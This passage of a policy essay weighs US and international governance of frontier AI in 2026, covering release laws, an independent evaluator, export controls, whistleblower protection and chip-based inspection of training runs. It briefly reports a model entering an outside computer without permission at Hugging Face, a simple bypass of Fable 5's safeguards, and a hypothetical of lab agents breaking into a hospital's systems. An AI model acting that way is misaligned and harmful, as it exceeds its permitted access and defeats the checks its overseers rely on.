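| Detectability | Large plants and material that inspectors can weigh | Very low | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not |

Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, because few companies can make the best ones and a large training run needs a great many. But an inspector can learn a lot about uranium's likely use from a sample, since fuel for most power stations contains about 3 to 5% uranium-235, while bomb material usually contains around 90%. The chips in a data centre give no equivalent sign, because the same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model.

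In 1946 the government had already paid for the atomic plants, so Congress only had to keep them in public hands. Under a similar law for AI, the government would have to buy out private shareholders.

Encryption is a better guide to open-weight models, because published weights can't be recalled, just as nobody could recall Zimmermann's program once it was on the internet. It is a poor guide to closed models, since the government had no way to switch off copies of an encryption program. In June 2026, one letter was enough to make Fable 5 unavailable worldwide.

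Encryption also mostly protects the people who use it. Its spread made work harder for police and spies, but it made banks and their customers safer. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as much as defenders, so the case for letting everyone have it is weaker than the case for encryption.

The free-speech argument may also be weaker for model weights. Fletcher's reasoning depended on people being able to read source code, and she expressed no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs. Model weights are billions of numbers that people cannot read in the ordinary sense, so a court might treat them more like object code. Even if a court protected published weights as speech, that would not settle whether a customer's access to a closed model is protected.

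AI may also become harder to control over time. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics and has changed fairly little since 1945, but the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as chips and training methods improve. Some years from now, a university or a criminal group may be able to build a model that only a few companies can build today. Controls on chips could work for a while, as controls on uranium did, and then fail for the same reason as the controls on encryption.

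## Which changes in national law would support cooperative deployment?

Congress could stop any one American party from setting the terms of a model's deployment alone, but cooperative deployment also requires the agreement of the foreign states the model affects. Today officials can cut off a model's foreign users in an evening without giving a reason, and a company can sell a dangerous model to Americans against its own testers' advice. A law on releases could limit both powers. It would work best alongside an independent evaluator, legal limits on military use, narrower export powers, and protection for suppliers who refuse a contract term and employees who report a danger.

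### What companies and legislators have proposed

On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, OpenAI proposed a federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The law would make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a launch. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could launch without penalty.

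In a line-by-line annotation of *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that an evaluator with no power to withhold permission is not really a gate. Publicity and lawsuits may deter ordinary carelessness, but they cannot undo a biological attack. Because a launch goes ahead automatically if CAISI misses its deadline, the rule is also weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

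Eight days later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed something stricter, a law that would let the government block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. Two days after Anthropic published the proposal, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreign access to the company's models, without the safeguards against misuse that Anthropic had recommended.

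In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan first wrote a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its federal testing programme would have been voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they replaced much of the draft with the FRONTIER Act. That bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that smaller developers would have lighter duties.

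| Proposal | Who tests | Power to stop a release | State laws on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI | None | Replaced |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, with an independent review | Yes | Kept, unless the federal law is at least as strong |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors | Not among the main duties its sponsors list | Replaced |

In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders to hold a vote on their bill for compulsory testing by the Energy Department, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

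OpenAI's plan leaves authority over model releases almost entirely with the developer, while Anthropic's would divide it between the developer and the government. OpenAI calls for democracies to share information and coordinate their response to serious incidents, but its plan gives foreign governments no say over who can use an American model.

### A law on releases

Congress would have to write this law from scratch, because no federal statute sets general rules for releasing a model. It could combine parts of the two companies' plans with Khan's criticisms:

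1. A developer notifies the evaluator 30 days before it releases a model above a published threshold.
2. The evaluator tests the model for a fixed list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, and gives the developer written findings.
3. The evaluator can take one extension of 14 days. After that, the developer may launch unless an official has issued an order.
4. To block or restrict a model, the official must show that it adds substantially to a listed danger and that no milder measure would be enough. The official must treat equally capable models alike.
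5. The developer can appeal to a court, which must rule within ten days.
6. If a danger appears after launch, the official can issue an emergency order under the same test. It lapses after seven days unless a judge extends it.

The White House and the commerce secretary could no longer bargain privately over each launch, and developers could no longer make the final decision on their most dangerous models. Judges would gain power over both the executive branch and developers.

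The law could also recognise access agreements for models that a company releases to selected partners first. The company, the evaluator and participating allied governments would sign each agreement, and none of them could add or remove a partner alone, except under an emergency order. Without such agreements, the law would make American decisions fairer, but foreign hospitals and banks would still depend on them.

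One common objection is that reviews protect large companies from competition. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favours light regulation, fears that the voluntary review could become "a bottleneck only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate" (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026). His objection would apply even more to a compulsory review. Khan similarly compares audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it joins the leading companies.

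Anthropic's thresholds would mostly solve this, since they would exempt a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget. But they would exempt it even if its model could design a pathogen. A better rule might cover any model that scores high enough on a short screening test, and have the government pay for the full review of small developers' models. Small companies would still lose some time, but that seems reasonable for a model that dangerous.

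Stout also worries that officials could use a review to pressure developers over lawful content. The fixed list of dangers is meant to prevent this, and Congress could explicitly forbid reviewers to consider the political slant of a model's output. The appeal would also help. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to get a censor's approval for each film. The Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, and that any ban before a court ruling must be brief. Judges might not treat a model like a film, but a release law that met these conditions would be much easier to defend.

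His third objection is that models improve gradually at finding software flaws, so a single release may add too little risk to justify a review. Gradual improvement could also create a loophole in the model law. If each new model were 10% more dangerous than the last, each might pass review, but after ten releases the danger would be about 2.6 times as great (1.1^10). The evaluator should therefore compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the models available at the start of the year, and review the baseline from time to time. Minor updates could skip the full review, as OpenAI proposes.

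### An independent evaluator

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports and sent the June letter. The FRONTIER Act would leave the evaluator in the same department. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong essay, notes that the July text lets the commerce secretary appoint the new under secretary without Senate confirmation. It suggests this is probably a drafting quirk left over from an earlier version, in which the secretary appointed CAISI's director. Congress could require confirmation by adding one sentence to the bill.

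Making the evaluator independent of the president is harder. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the president must be able to dismiss the single director of an agency that enforces the law. One way around this is to separate testing from enforcement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, is part of Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. A similar office could test models and publish the results, while an executive official decided whether to issue an order. The official could ignore the results, but the public and the courts would know.

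The NSA would lose its role in deciding which models count. It could still run classified hacking tests for the evaluator, which should answer the objection that a civilian office would miss dangers only intelligence agencies understand.

Private auditors are another option, and both OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors rely on them. But the developer would hire and pay them, and Khan notes that hardly any organisations are qualified to audit frontier AI. Private auditing makes most sense when there are too many companies for the government to inspect. Khan thinks that with about five leading labs, government testers could be quicker to set up and harder for the industry to influence.

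They would need more money. According to Khan, the June draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. If five labs each released five covered models a year, that would fund $4 million of work per model, compared with $600,000 under CAISI's current $15 million budget. Congress could raise the money through a fixed fee on large developers. The $100 million would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

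Money would not completely remove the industry's influence. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its tests with the labs, because they have most of the expertise. Khan warns that whoever designs the test for a danger largely decides what counts as dangerous. She recommends publishing the methods, having outsiders check them and leaving the final wording to the public body. The evaluator would also have to hire people from the labs, so it would need rules on shareholdings and on how soon staff could return to the labs.

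### Military limits in law

Congress could permanently prohibit a military use of AI in the laws that govern the armed forces, or refuse to fund it in the annual spending bill. Refusing funding is quicker, but the ban expires with that year's bill. Congress already legislates on military AI. In December 2025 it included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI in its annual defence act, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

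A ban on autonomous killing might require a person to approve each attack on people, with an exception for defence against incoming missiles. It would also need to define approval so that a quick glance at a model's suggestion did not count. To limit surveillance, Congress could require agencies to get a court order before using AI to analyse data they have bought about Americans. In April 2024, the House voted 219 to 199 for a broader bill that would have barred agencies from buying such data without a warrant, but the Senate never voted on it.

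Discretion would move from the defence secretary to Congress. Suppliers would also lose some influence, because the rules would no longer depend on which company had the strongest bargaining position at the time.

The Pentagon's best objection is that an enemy would not follow the same rules, and a human who decides too slowly could lose a battle. Congress could allow the president to waive the limit in an emergency, provided that he told the defence committees within 48 hours and the waiver ended after 30 days. A president might abuse this power, but he would at least have to disclose each waiver to people who control his budget.

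### Narrower export powers

The pending Remote Access Security Act would settle whether the Commerce Department can treat the use of a model over a network as an export. Passed alone, however, it would move the United States further towards state control, because it would strengthen the legal basis for letters like the one Anthropic received in June. Congress could give the department this power on four conditions, by amending the Export Control Reform Act:

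- The power covers listed capabilities and named countries or users, not all foreigners.
- An is-informed letter about a model expires after 30 days unless BIS publishes a rule.
- Vetted users in allied countries, including government testers, need no licence.
- Companies can challenge the decision under the ordinary law on federal agencies, from which export decisions are now mostly exempt.

The department would gain clear authority over suspicious bulk use, such as a Chinese lab using a model's answers to copy it, but could no longer exclude everyone indefinitely. Allied governments would gain a right they could rely on when making plans. BIS set a precedent for favouring allies in April 2024, when it dropped most of its licence requirements for Britain and Australia as part of a defence partnership.

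Security officials would reply that spies can operate through a company in London as easily as one in Beijing. They can, but chip controls face the same problem, and the department deals with it by naming the front companies it finds. A published rule might also reveal what American intelligence knows, but the 30-day letter would give officials time to act first, and a judge could read the secret evidence in private.

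### Suppliers who refuse

The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the government may not cancel a contract because the contractor criticised it. But the contractor has to prove that motive. In Anthropic's case, two courts disagreed about the motives of the same Pentagon officials, so a better law would depend less on motive.

Congress could amend both supply-chain laws so that a designation requires deception, sabotage or foreign control. Openly refusing a contract term would not be grounds for one. Except in an emergency, the supplier would see the unclassified evidence and reply before the decision, and one court would hear any challenge. The defence secretary would lose a powerful threat against suppliers who refuse terms. Small suppliers would gain the most, since few can afford lawyers like Anthropic's.

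The main objection is the D.C. Circuit's point that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. But the Pentagon has milder ways to deal with such a risk. It can test each version before installing it, keep the old one until the new one passes, or buy from someone else. It could still keep a risky product out of a particular weapon without labeling the whole company a threat.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, would go much further. They want universities, funders and professional bodies to have a protected veto over military transfers and deployments, though not over research or publication. Surveillance of marginalised groups, a breach of international law or a credible plan for military use could trigger the veto. People likely to be harmed would share the decision, and the process would include appeals and protection from retaliation. The paper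 compares the veto to an ethics board's power to refuse a medical trial.

Their paper includes a simple model of why ethics reviews fail without a veto. Each of *n* organisations has an equal share of the responsibility, and all of them have to coordinate to stop a harmful use. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

ρ = α^(n−1) / n,

where α is the chance that each additional organisation cooperates. With the paper's default values, α = 0.95 and n = 6, ρ is about 0.13. With a veto, the authors simply set ρ to 1. The formula is a neat illustration of how responsibility gets lost in a long chain, but the benefit of the veto is an assumption rather than a result.

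A veto over all military use would also let unelected bodies overrule Congress. The paper accepts that hostile groups might capture the veto, and that it would leave deeper inequalities in place. A more modest version, which is easier to defend, would let a university or company refuse to take part without punishment, but not stop the government from finding another supplier. The paper points out that much of this needs no treaty, since universities can change their contracts and funders can attach conditions to grants.

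### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Federal law protects employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, but a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may have no crime to report. OpenAI's plan would protect employees who report severe risks. The June draft of the House bill had a strong section on such protections, but the July version dropped it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, calls this omission odd because the bill would create a confidential channel for employees to report incidents but would not stop their employer from firing them afterwards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes a similar complaint.

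Congress could easily restore the section by copying existing laws for finance. Employees would gain some power over executives. Companies might object that staff could leak trade secrets on the pretext of safety, so the law could protect reports to the evaluator and to Congress more strongly than reports to newspapers. It would also have to define the risks that employees can report, or courts would struggle to apply it.

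Incident reporting has a similar problem with definitions. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, but by Khan's account, officials four years later still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident. Concrete examples might work better than a phrase such as "critical safety incident". For instance, a law could give developers 72 hours to report that a model had entered an outside computer without permission. That rule would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that the break-in also led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to seek new rules on containing models.

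Companies will report incidents more honestly if a report they file promptly cannot become the main evidence for a fine. This protection should not cover deliberate or concealed violations. Developers of open-weight models cannot see what users do with them, so security firms and victims would need to be able to report incidents involving those models.

### June 2026 under the model law

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so under the model law the review would have started by 10 May. The review might well have missed the problem, as the testers did before the launch, so the emergency procedure would have mattered more.

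According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, officials first called Dario Amodei about the bypass. The letter arrived at 5:23 on Friday afternoon, and Anthropic's staff met the administration in Washington on Monday. Mowshowitz describes the bypass as little more than asking the model to "fix this code", and agrees with Anthropic that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

| | What happened | Under the model law |
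|---|---|---|
| Notice | A phone call, then a letter that took effect at once | Written findings, with a day to reply unless an attack was under way |
| Evidence | No reasons in the letter | A test of Fable and similar models, with a public summary |
| Scope | All foreigners, for every use of two models | The dangerous function, for all users of equally capable models |
| Duration | Eighteen days, with no end date in advance | Seven days, unless a judge extended it |
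| Appeal | A customer's lawsuit that produced no ruling | A ruling within ten days |

Suppose the evaluator gave each model 100 hacking tasks that weekend. If Fable completed 60 with the bypass and GPT-5.5 completed 58, the government would have to restrict both models or neither, because restricting Fable alone would break the rule on equal treatment. If GPT-5.5 completed only 20, the government would have a much better case for restricting Fable alone. It could order Anthropic to turn off Fable's advanced coding functions for a week while the company fixed the safeguards. A dentist in Lyon and Anthropic's foreign engineers could still ask Fable questions during that week.

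If Fable was dangerous, however, the model law would have given the government more power than it had in June. The order would have covered Americans too, including criminals, and could have lasted longer than 18 days if a judge kept extending it. So the reform could help the government as well as companies.

Congress would also have to stop the Commerce Department from restricting models by export letter. Otherwise, officials in a hurry would probably send a letter instead of following the new legal process.

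### What can change without Congress

Agencies and companies could adopt weaker versions of most of these reforms now.

| Reform | Possible now | Needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | The White House publishes its review framework, with deadlines and reasons | Duties on a company that declines, and a power to block sales to Americans |
| Evaluator | CAISI publishes its results | Protection from the president, and lasting funds |
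| Military use | The Pentagon tightens its own policy | Limits the defence secretary cannot cancel |
| Exports | BIS puts end dates in its letters and exempts allied testers | Ordinary court review, and settled authority over remote access |
| Suppliers | The Pentagon promises notice before a designation | Narrower definitions in both supply-chain laws |
| Reporting | Companies promise not to punish staff who go to regulators | A right to sue, and compulsory reports |

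Publishing the framework would probably do the most good for the least effort. Dean Ball argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Officials who had to publish a standard would first have to agree on one. Ball has an interest in the matter because he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team, as he announced according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. But critics without such a job have made a similar complaint. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also argued for relying on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

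Companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI could go further and agree by contract to let a committee that included allied governments choose the first partners for a new model, as long as American officials did not object. But a future chief executive could end the contract, and a future president could revoke an executive order in a day.

### Could Congress pass it?

The White House is the largest obstacle. President Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Two months earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in Congress to his opposition. His administration has still restricted particular companies through letters, contracts and private requests. A release law would take away much of its freedom to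 decide case by case, so Trump might oppose it even if he agreed that some models were too dangerous to release.

*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer to lead the Senate, wants mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a joint committee on AI. In a letter to both candidates, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, and 11 to override a veto if all 100 senators voted. An override would also require a two-thirds majority in the House.

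Voters seem to want action on AI. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans think the country should have safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But "guardrails" can mean almost anything, and many voters may have been thinking about how data centres affect their electricity bills. Hickok and Rotenberg also warn the new majority not to repeat Schumer's private meetings on AI in 2023. Their warning is reasonable, since it would be inconsistent for senators to negotiate a law against secret reviews in secret with the labs.

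The current bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trahan will then be in the House majority, and Obernolte's support could still help attract Republicans.

The most likely bargain would give the White House and the industry an end to separate state laws, which both want. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in December 2025 Trump tried to use federal funding to pressure states instead. Governors and legislators from both parties objected, Tech Policy Press reports. The June draft would have blocked state rules on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill is narrower, but its sponsors list the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models among those it would override.

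If Congress overrode the state laws in July 2027 but the federal evaluator was not ready until July 2029, developers would have two years with fewer binding duties than they have now. Khan considers this gap the most serious risk in OpenAI's plan. Congress could avoid it by keeping each state law in force until the matching federal rule was working. Anthropic's condition, that the federal law be at least as strong as its own proposal, would protect the states further but give Republicans less reason to agree.

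Lobbyists disagree with each other as well as with Congress. Groups from industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. This division may help a bill pass, because legislators can no longer assume that every AI company will oppose it.

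Any law that passed would end up in court. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to spell out the power to block a model instead of letting the evaluator define it. The vaguer bills would be harder to defend, although Congress could pass them more easily. A law with narrow grounds for blocking a model and quick appeals would have a decent chance of surviving a free-speech challenge.

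The annual defence bill may be the best way to pass these changes, because presidents are reluctant to veto a bill that covers military pay and weapons over one section they dislike. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits, but Congress overrode him within ten days.

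## What would lasting agreements between states require?

A national law on model releases binds only one country, and a later legislature can repeal it. An agreement between states would last only if outsiders could check that members were meeting their duties and each member had something valuable to lose by cheating or leaving. Governments are far from such an agreement. By December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI in several forums, but neither the United States nor China had accepted an international limit on releasing a model.

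### What exists now

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. But the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's statement and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) call it AI.

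Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington might have no duty to call, and Beijing might not answer. China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might make such refusals less likely.

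The two governments described their November talks in Shenzhen differently. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military AI. He first said this covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke only of "major" operations. The broader version would require a person to be involved whenever a drone picked a target, while under the narrower one a general could order an attack and leave every target to the drones.

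Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Voice of America found no written statement of one, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. President Biden and Xi did better in November 2024, when both governments confirmed in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

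China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants China and the United States to discuss rules that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump opposes global rules, Euronews reported from the Shenzhen summit in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China risks little by calling for global rules while the United States is certain to refuse them, so Wang's offer is weak evidence of which inspections Beijing would accept.

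The UN has two newer bodies on civilian AI. A scientific panel of 40 experts reports on risks and opportunities, and governments discuss them at an annual Global Dialogue. The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

A separate UN process in Geneva covers military AI. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments there agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The process works by consensus, so either Russia or the United States alone could block a strong text.

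| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it obliges them to do | How they can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Hold talks and set up the channel, as a political promise | Stop at any time |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | The two presidents | Nothing in writing | Nothing to leave |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publish reports; states have no duties | Experts can resign |
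| UN Global Dialogue | Any UN member | Nothing | Stay away |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Parties to a 1980 weapons convention | Negotiate; any new treaty would bind only states that accept it | One year's notice |
| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain and the EU, but not China | Nothing; members choose what to share | At any time |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China in July 2025 | States that choose to join | Depends on its charter | Depends on its charter |

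### An inspection agency backed by chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, describes four institutions that could build on one another.

The first is national regulation. A company would tell its government before starting a very large training run, and would later need approval for the riskiest runs and releases. The second is an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. It would turn the national rules into common standards, check that members followed them, and help poorer countries get access to AI.

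The third, a Secure Chips Agreement, would provide the penalty. Members would refuse to export large numbers of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts nuclear exports to countries that refuse inspection. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the main nuclear export list, but only one to three for many steps in making an AI chip. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive for long. But the penalty would work slowly, because a country that broke the rules could keep using the chips it already had.

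The agency and the chip agreement would make national rules more consistent, but they would not by themselves create cooperative deployment, because neither would decide on releases. An American company would still need approval only from American regulators, and a British hospital would have no say.

### A joint project

Belfield's fourth institution is the US-led partnership between allied governments and developers. Its model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's tier reflects its contribution and affects how much technology it gets and when. Requiring consensus could cause gridlock, and majority voting could leave Washington outvoted, so Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and consult its allies, who could object or withdraw.

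That protection is weak, as Turkey found out. It was a partner in the F-35 programme and made parts for the aircraft, but the United States removed it in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. In an AI partnership on those terms, the American state would have control and the foreign partners would be investors.

Intelsat, an international venture founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave its members firmer rights. Members' votes depended on how much they invested. Comsat, the American member, started with 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of members with at least another 12.5%. Under permanent rules that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and important decisions normally needed two-thirds. Forethought has studied Intelsat as a model for a joint AGI project.

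Suppose an AI venture gave the United States 40% of the votes and six allies 10% each, and required a two-thirds vote to release a model or change the list of users. The United States would need the support of three allies to do either. The six allies together would have only 60%, so they could not act without the United States, but any four of them could block a decision.

The American government might accept an arrangement like Intelsat, which let it start with most of the power and give it up gradually. But a member that held a copy of the model's weights could leave with it, which would be hard to do with a satellite. China might also stay out and help to set up a rival, as the Soviet Union did with Intersputnik in 1971.

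### A cap on training

Some proposals would limit what anyone may build. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. That is a twentieth of the figure Belfield gives for training GPT-4, a model from 2023. Anyone with more than the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

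The low chip limit follows from the cap. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations.

A cap would not restrict who may use models that fall below it or already exist, so each country could still give its own armed forces exclusive access to them.

| Design | Who would control release | Likely place for China |
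|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | Each country's regulator, under common standards | Outside at first, in Belfield's view |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Each country's regulator, with chip supplies at stake | Outside, with a path to more chips if it complies |
| US-led partnership | Mainly the US government | Outside |
| Intelsat-style venture | Members, by weighted vote | Could join, or build a rival |
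| Training cap | Nobody above the cap; each country below it | A founding member |

### How inspectors could check

Inspectors first need to know how large a forbidden project would be. A run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, would take 100 days on about

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 H100s,

where 8.64 × 10^6 is the number of seconds in 100 days. A run at MIRI's cap would need only about 290. At 700 watts each, 29,000 chips draw 20 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide. The smaller cluster draws 0.2 megawatts and could fit in an office building. So a strict cap is much harder to verify than a loose one.

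**Counting chips.** Each advanced chip would get a unique number, and makers and sellers would record every transfer in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the registered chips. If 5,000 of 100,000 registered chips were missing, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95^60).

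A trusted computer can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds, round trip, cannot be much more than 400 kilometres away by cable. If a smuggler moved a chip from Frankfurt to Shanghai, its replies to a computer in Frankfurt would take at least 88 milliseconds longer. Belfield's figure of a few microseconds is far too low. A cheat can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but cannot make it seem nearer.

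Inspectors can use satellite images and electricity records to find data centres. On site, they would open randomly chosen racks, compare the chips with the registry and look for tampering, without needing to see the model.

**Checking declared workloads.** *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The developer later declares how it trained the model, and an inspector repeats a few short stretches of the training to see whether the fingerprints match. Another method sends demanding puzzles to chips that are supposedly idle. If a chip returns its answer late, it may be running something else.

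| Step | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Registered chips that have disappeared | Chips sold before the registry began, smuggled chips, and undeclared Chinese production | Could start soon; no international registry exists |
| Locating | A chip that has moved to another region | Chips that are switched off or lack the feature | Nvidia built optional software for this in 2025 |
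| Inspecting | Large undeclared sites and tampering | Small or well-disguised sites | Familiar from arms control, but untested for AI |
| Checking workloads | A declared run that was larger or different | Training disguised as ordinary use | Research stage |

The last gap is growing. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training producing answers, which can look a lot like serving customers.

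Promises about access are much easier to check than limits on training. If Washington cut off a London bank's access to a model, the bank would know within seconds, without an inspector. Secret military use is the hardest to check, because inspectors cannot tell from the chips what a model is for.

### Cheating, secrecy and cheaper computing

Many sceptics think an "IAEA for AI" is a poor analogy because software is easy to copy and hide. Belfield agrees that a finished model is easy to copy and hide, but argues that a frontier training run is not, because it needs enormous amounts of equipment and power.

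That reply holds only if training continues to require a large amount of computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it would fall 64-fold in four years, and about 450 chips could do the work of the cluster of 29,000. The agency could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would soon be inspecting universities and ordinary companies.

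A state could also cheat by dividing a training run among several buildings. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took only 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. A government determined to hide a project could probably accept a delay of that size, though the delay might be longer for a large model.

The newest models will probably keep needing large clusters, because leading labs will use better methods to build stronger models. An agreement could therefore slow the most advanced projects and give hospitals and power companies time to fix their systems, but it could not stop today's abilities from eventually spreading. Belfield accepts that the four institutions would make much less sense if cheaper methods, or training spread across many sites, removed the need for huge data centres.

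Inspections are hard to agree on because they can expose secrets. An inspector who can examine a lab's computers may be able to steal its methods, and American drug companies opposed inspections for biological weapons in the 1990s for a similar reason. Checking only a few randomly chosen racks of computers would reveal less, but neither the Pentagon nor China's army would let the other country's inspectors into a classified data centre. Nuclear inspectors never solved this problem, since the five recognised nuclear powers can keep their weapons sites closed. Under an AI treaty, inspectors could count the chips going into military sites without looking inside, which would limit the size of a secret project but not its purpose.

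Inspectors would also have to detect violations quickly. If they visited twice a year, a 100-day training run could start and finish between visits, so the largest sites would need continuous monitoring. Someone would also have to act on what the inspectors found, and the Baruch Plan failed partly because of disagreement over how to punish violations.

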